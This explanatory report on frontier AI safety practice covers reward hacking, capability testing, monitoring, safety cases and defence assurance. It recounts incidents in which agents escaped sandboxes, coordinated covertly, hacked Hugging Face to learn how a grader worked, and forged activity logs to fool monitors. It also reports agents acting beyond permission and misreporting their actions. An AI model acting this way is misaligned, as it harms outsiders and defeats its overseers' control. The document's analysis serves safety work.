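Behavioural training follows, much of it by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader serves as a specification, and models learn to exploit its gaps, which researchers call reward hacking. In a well-known older case, a game-playing agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing a boat race.

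The developer then tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open unprecedented ones. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development.

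In adversarial testing, people or other models try to make the system misbehave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continually try to escape its research systems or contact agents they should not be able to reach. OpenAI releases a model in stages, first on isolated computers, then to employees, then to the public, with a safety review before each step.

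According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers monitor the model throughout, inspecting its internal activity at every word fragment and passing suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors.

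The last step is repair. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during a trial by employees, in ways that existing tests had missed. The company withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, improved training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

### Why developers work this way

Much useful work has no specification. For example, a user may want an agent to find out why a program crashes and fix it without disrupting anyone's work. Nobody can define every acceptable fix, but a person can often recognise a good one. Developers can use such judgements to train a model, but they would need a definition to prove that its fixes are acceptable.

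Frontier language models can do far more than any system with a built-in guarantee. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in commercial software and combined them into working attacks. In August, the company determined that its next model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity capability. These abilities are dangerous, but defenders also need them, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. No verified network described in the earlier sections has comparable abilities. CaMeL can plan varied office tasks only because a language model writes its programs. Progress in general models also led ARIA to cancel its specialised training project.

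Trial and repair can also reveal failures that nobody thought to formalise, as it did with the long-task model. A later case shows that repairs can speed up the response. During training in September, a model reached the live internet through a network misconfiguration. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI had taken weeks to recognise the July incident described below.

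But the September model did get out. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a November report by the Chinese news site IT之家. The company has since built a control that can stop research workloads within 35 seconds of an order.

### The July incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The tests ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and each agent was supposed to work alone without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents left each other messages and reached the internet through a shared service for installing software. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

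Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Most already had the correct answers through a shortcut. The grader did not check for this, but the agents' written reasoning shows that they expected it to reject answers obtained that way, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

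The plan already included two constraints that could have prevented the attack: no internet access and no communication between separate tests. Both were easy to state beforehand. The shared service undermined them because every sandbox could reach it and it had its own internet connection.

Engineers could have given each test a private copy of the software packages and deleted it afterwards. The specification would be that nothing one test writes can affect what another test reads. It would cover every message channel between tests, including those nobody had thought of, just as the LLMbda theorem covers leaks its designers did not list. Proving it for a large research cluster would be much harder than for a quadcopter, and private copies would take storage and engineering time. But neither the specification nor the proof would require understanding the model.

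Telling the agents to stop after a fixed amount of computing might also have helped. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. However, such a limit could hide abilities that appear only after long effort, which the test was meant to reveal.

The broader rule, "do not harm outsiders while solving the task", is easy to write in English but has no general mathematical definition, though training can encourage a model to follow it. The evaluators ran this test without OpenAI's production instructions and surrounding software because they wanted to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that adding them could reduce attacks on infrastructure in the test more than a hundredfold.

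With so many agents, even a hundredfold reduction in the rate of attacks may not be enough. If one agent in 100 would attack the infrastructure, about 12 of 1,200 agents would do so. If safeguards cut the rate to one in 10,000 and the agents acted independently, there would still be an 11% chance that at least one attacked. In July, agents passed their discoveries on, so one agent's success could help hundreds of others.

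OpenAI's monitors would also have helped, but they did not cover these tests. When the company replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitoring system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and over 30 hours before the breach. This is encouraging but weak evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI already knew about this one when it improved its monitoring.

An internal team had also noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May, but those who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood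 Research, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July.

Models from Anthropic, another AI developer, broke into three real organisations during tests. The models had been told that the tests were simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected. One older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped. Better training may explain the difference, but an automatic check of the network connection before each test would have protected the organisations from both models.

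### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. She said the new model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

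Developers could have written a partial rule against the second fault, such as requiring an agent to use only the tools its user has approved and to ask before any payment, deletion or message to an outsider. A program like CaMeL's interpreter can enforce this rule, but deciding what a request permits is difficult. If a user says "clean up my inbox", deleting advertisements is probably fine, but deleting old contracts is not.

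Lu and Bengio describe an Australian user who asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The rule "cancel only your own user's bookings" would have prevented this. It seems obvious afterwards, but few developers would have thought to add it to a general assistant. The gym should have enforced the rule on its own server, where it would apply to every agent and every person.

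Dishonesty about actions also has a partial remedy. A conventional program can use records outside the agent's control to list every file the agent changed and every message it sent, so the user does not have to rely on the agent's account. But such records cannot confirm a statement like "I checked the contract carefully".

The decision shows that testing can stop a faulty model before release. It also shows the drawback of looking for evidence late, because OpenAI had already invested in training the model. The company may recover part of that investment, since it hopes to use the same underlying model for further training. Like the retrained TaxiNet, the newer version was not better in every respect.

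### Safety cases for training

In August, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It said it needed more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for a more permanent requirement that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

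*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers of these models should be able to explain, through safety cases, why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, it said it had introduced them.

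The September guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. They include checking training tasks for opportunities to cheat, tracking whether models recognise tests, using checkpoints from the run to attack the sandbox, and keeping records that nobody can alter. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve a run, and staff would record their dissent. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to RL training, not to internal or public deployment.

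A safety case must connect such measures to a claim. Lee and colleagues use a common method called claims, arguments and evidence. For a training run, the top claim might be that the model will not harm anyone outside the company. One subclaim could be that the sandbox prevents escape, and another that staff will stop an escaped agent before it does damage. The evidence would be test results and proofs, and the arguments would be the reasons that evidence is enough.

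Suppose tests suggest that one run in 100 escapes and that monitoring misses one escape in 20. If the two failures are independent, one run in 2,000 escapes undetected. They may not be independent, because a model capable of finding a flaw in the sandbox may also be capable of hiding from the monitor. In July, agents developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. If every escaping agent deceived the monitor, one run in 100 would escape undetected. Write-once records would not prevent this, because the first entry could already be false.

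An inability argument claims that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause a certain kind of harm. This is often the easiest claim to test, but it fails once a later model acquires the skill. A comparative argument claims that a model is no worse than an existing system, but Lee and colleagues warn that nobody may ever have certified that system.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which draws on established safety engineering, defines a safety case as an argument about deployment "in a given context". A general-purpose model is used in thousands of contexts. A company that builds one into a factory robot needs the model developer's evidence to argue that the robot is safe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers do not currently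 supply safety cases for their models as components of larger systems.

Barrett and colleagues also warn that a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system, because staff under time pressure can have an AI model write a coherent document that nobody has thought through. They therefore want the people who approve a system to show that they can explain the argument, predict the effects of a change, and say what they do not understand. They applied the method to a fictional robotics company but did not try the proposed tests on real decision-makers.

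Independent assessors could challenge both the document and the understanding behind it. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. One, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

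### A framework for US defence

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues propose a similar method for the US Department of Defense, where most of them work in the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The method's top claim is that a system used within its defined scope will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life.

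The process has three phases. To prepare, a programme first writes an assurance plan that sets out how it will build and maintain its argument. It then establishes assurance by collecting evidence for each claim and obtaining approval. Once the system is in service, the programme maintains assurance by repeating checks at intervals and after important changes.

The framework is meant to connect reviews that different offices now conduct separately. In one of the paper's examples, a cybersecurity team looks for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot even though a manipulated image could make it move dangerously. If the reviews shared a single argument, someone would have to supply evidence that false sensor data cannot cause a dangerous movement.

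Kapusta and colleagues do not prescribe how to obtain that evidence. A team could use a verified speed limiter, thousands of tests, or both. This flexibility lets one framework cover very different systems, but it also means completing the process does not guarantee any particular level of safety. By their definition, a system is "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the claim and accept the case for it, but those stakeholders could be wrong.

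### AIQ: predicting when a model will work

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified programme (AIQ) aims to give such evidence a mathematical basis. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes two groups of researchers. The first develops theories that predict the outputs of transformer models, with formal guarantees on how well a model will perform. The second tests those predictions. Kitware, a software company with a $3.7 million contract for this work, is building a test system called MAGNET.

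MAGNET will compare the theories' predictions with the behaviour of current, full-scale models on large sets of text and image tasks. It will also generate difficult problems unlike those in the existing data. An "evaluation card" will record each claim and its conditions, as a kind of contract between developers and evaluators.

Suppose a theory predicts that a model will answer at least 90% of questions of a certain type correctly. Evaluators draw 1,000 new questions of that type at random, and the model answers 850 correctly. If the prediction were true, a result that low would occur less than once in a million tests, so the theory or one of its assumptions is almost certainly wrong. If the model instead answers 920 correctly, the theory has passed one test, but it could still fail for another type of question. A theory could also pass every test because it predicts very little, such as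 at least 10% correct answers.

A successful theory could predict performance on questions unlike those in the test sample, which ordinary test statistics cannot do. Whether such theories exist for large models is still an open question. As of December 2025, Kitware had reported only a workshop paper on the design of evaluations, and no guarantee established by the programme for a full-scale model.

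### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that using frontier language models for national security is lowering safety standards that took decades to establish. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop risk analysis for nuclear power. He proposed an upper limit of one death per 10,000 people a year and a design target of one per 100 million.

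No comparable limits exist for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used their own judgements instead, citing a race with China and speculative threats to humanity's existence. Starr says that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks and society should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse the field of "safety revisionism", using terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" without the demanding standards they carry in safety engineering.

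OpenAI's proposal partly supports this criticism, because it uses the name of an established method without the method's usual rigour, which OpenAI openly says is not yet possible. A weak argument that outsiders can inspect is still better than none, but the danger is that a customer will treat an early safety case as equal to one for an aircraft.

People in defence reply that waiting also causes harm. Kapusta and colleagues say that the department must field AI faster than in the past to remain competitive, and that uncertainty about testing and requirements has delayed useful systems. They count damage to "mission outcomes" as a harm. For example, if a team searching for mines missed 10 in 100 without AI and 4 in 100 with it, refusing the AI would leave six more of every 100 mines in the ground.

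This comparison is persuasive only if the 4% also holds in the terrain where the team will work and against an enemy who changes how the mines look. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a safety standard because AI systems fail in different and unpredictable ways. Suppose the guards at each of 1,000 bases have a 1% chance of missing an intruder on a given night. If the bases' errors are independent, about 10 bases will fail each night. If all the bases instead use the same model, with the same error rate and perfectly shared errors, they will all fail together on about one night in a hundred. Both arrangements average 10 failures a night, but every base failing at once could lose a war.

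Khlaaf and Myers West add that adversaries could exploit unreliable models, so lower standards may destroy the advantage they are supposed to bring. Mission risk is therefore a reason both for and against lower standards. The defence framework does not resolve this, because it requires the remaining risks to be compared with the department's tolerance without specifying what that tolerance should be. A commander can judge the value of finding six more mines, but people who answer to the public need to set the limit on rare, catastrophic failures.

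### Evidence for models that soon disappear

OpenAI shelved GPT-6 Astra's successor less than a month after releasing Astra. At that pace, a model can become outdated before a thorough assessment is finished, and several versions could appear and be replaced during a four-month study like Apollo's.

By the 3/*n* rule, testers need 300,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that a model's failure rate is at most one in 100,000. If a person needs ten minutes to check each trial, checking them all takes 50,000 hours, or about 28 working years. An automated grader would be faster, but someone would have to show that it is reliable. Each new model also needs its own set of trials.

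The standards also change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. New dangers can justify changing the rules, but a developer that controls its own thresholds can also relax them when a model fails. Outsiders need to see the old rule, the new one and the reason for the change.

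Customers often have less control over a model than its developers do. Lee and colleagues note that a supplier may update a model without notice, so a customer may be using a different model from the one it assessed. A contract can require the supplier to keep a fixed version available and announce changes. The customer can also separate claims that depend on the model from those that do not, such as a proof about a robot's speed limiter. After an update, it then has to renew only the claims that depend on the model.

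A military customer could freeze one version of a model and study it for years, but its adversaries would meanwhile gain access to newer models, which they could use to search for flaws in the old one.
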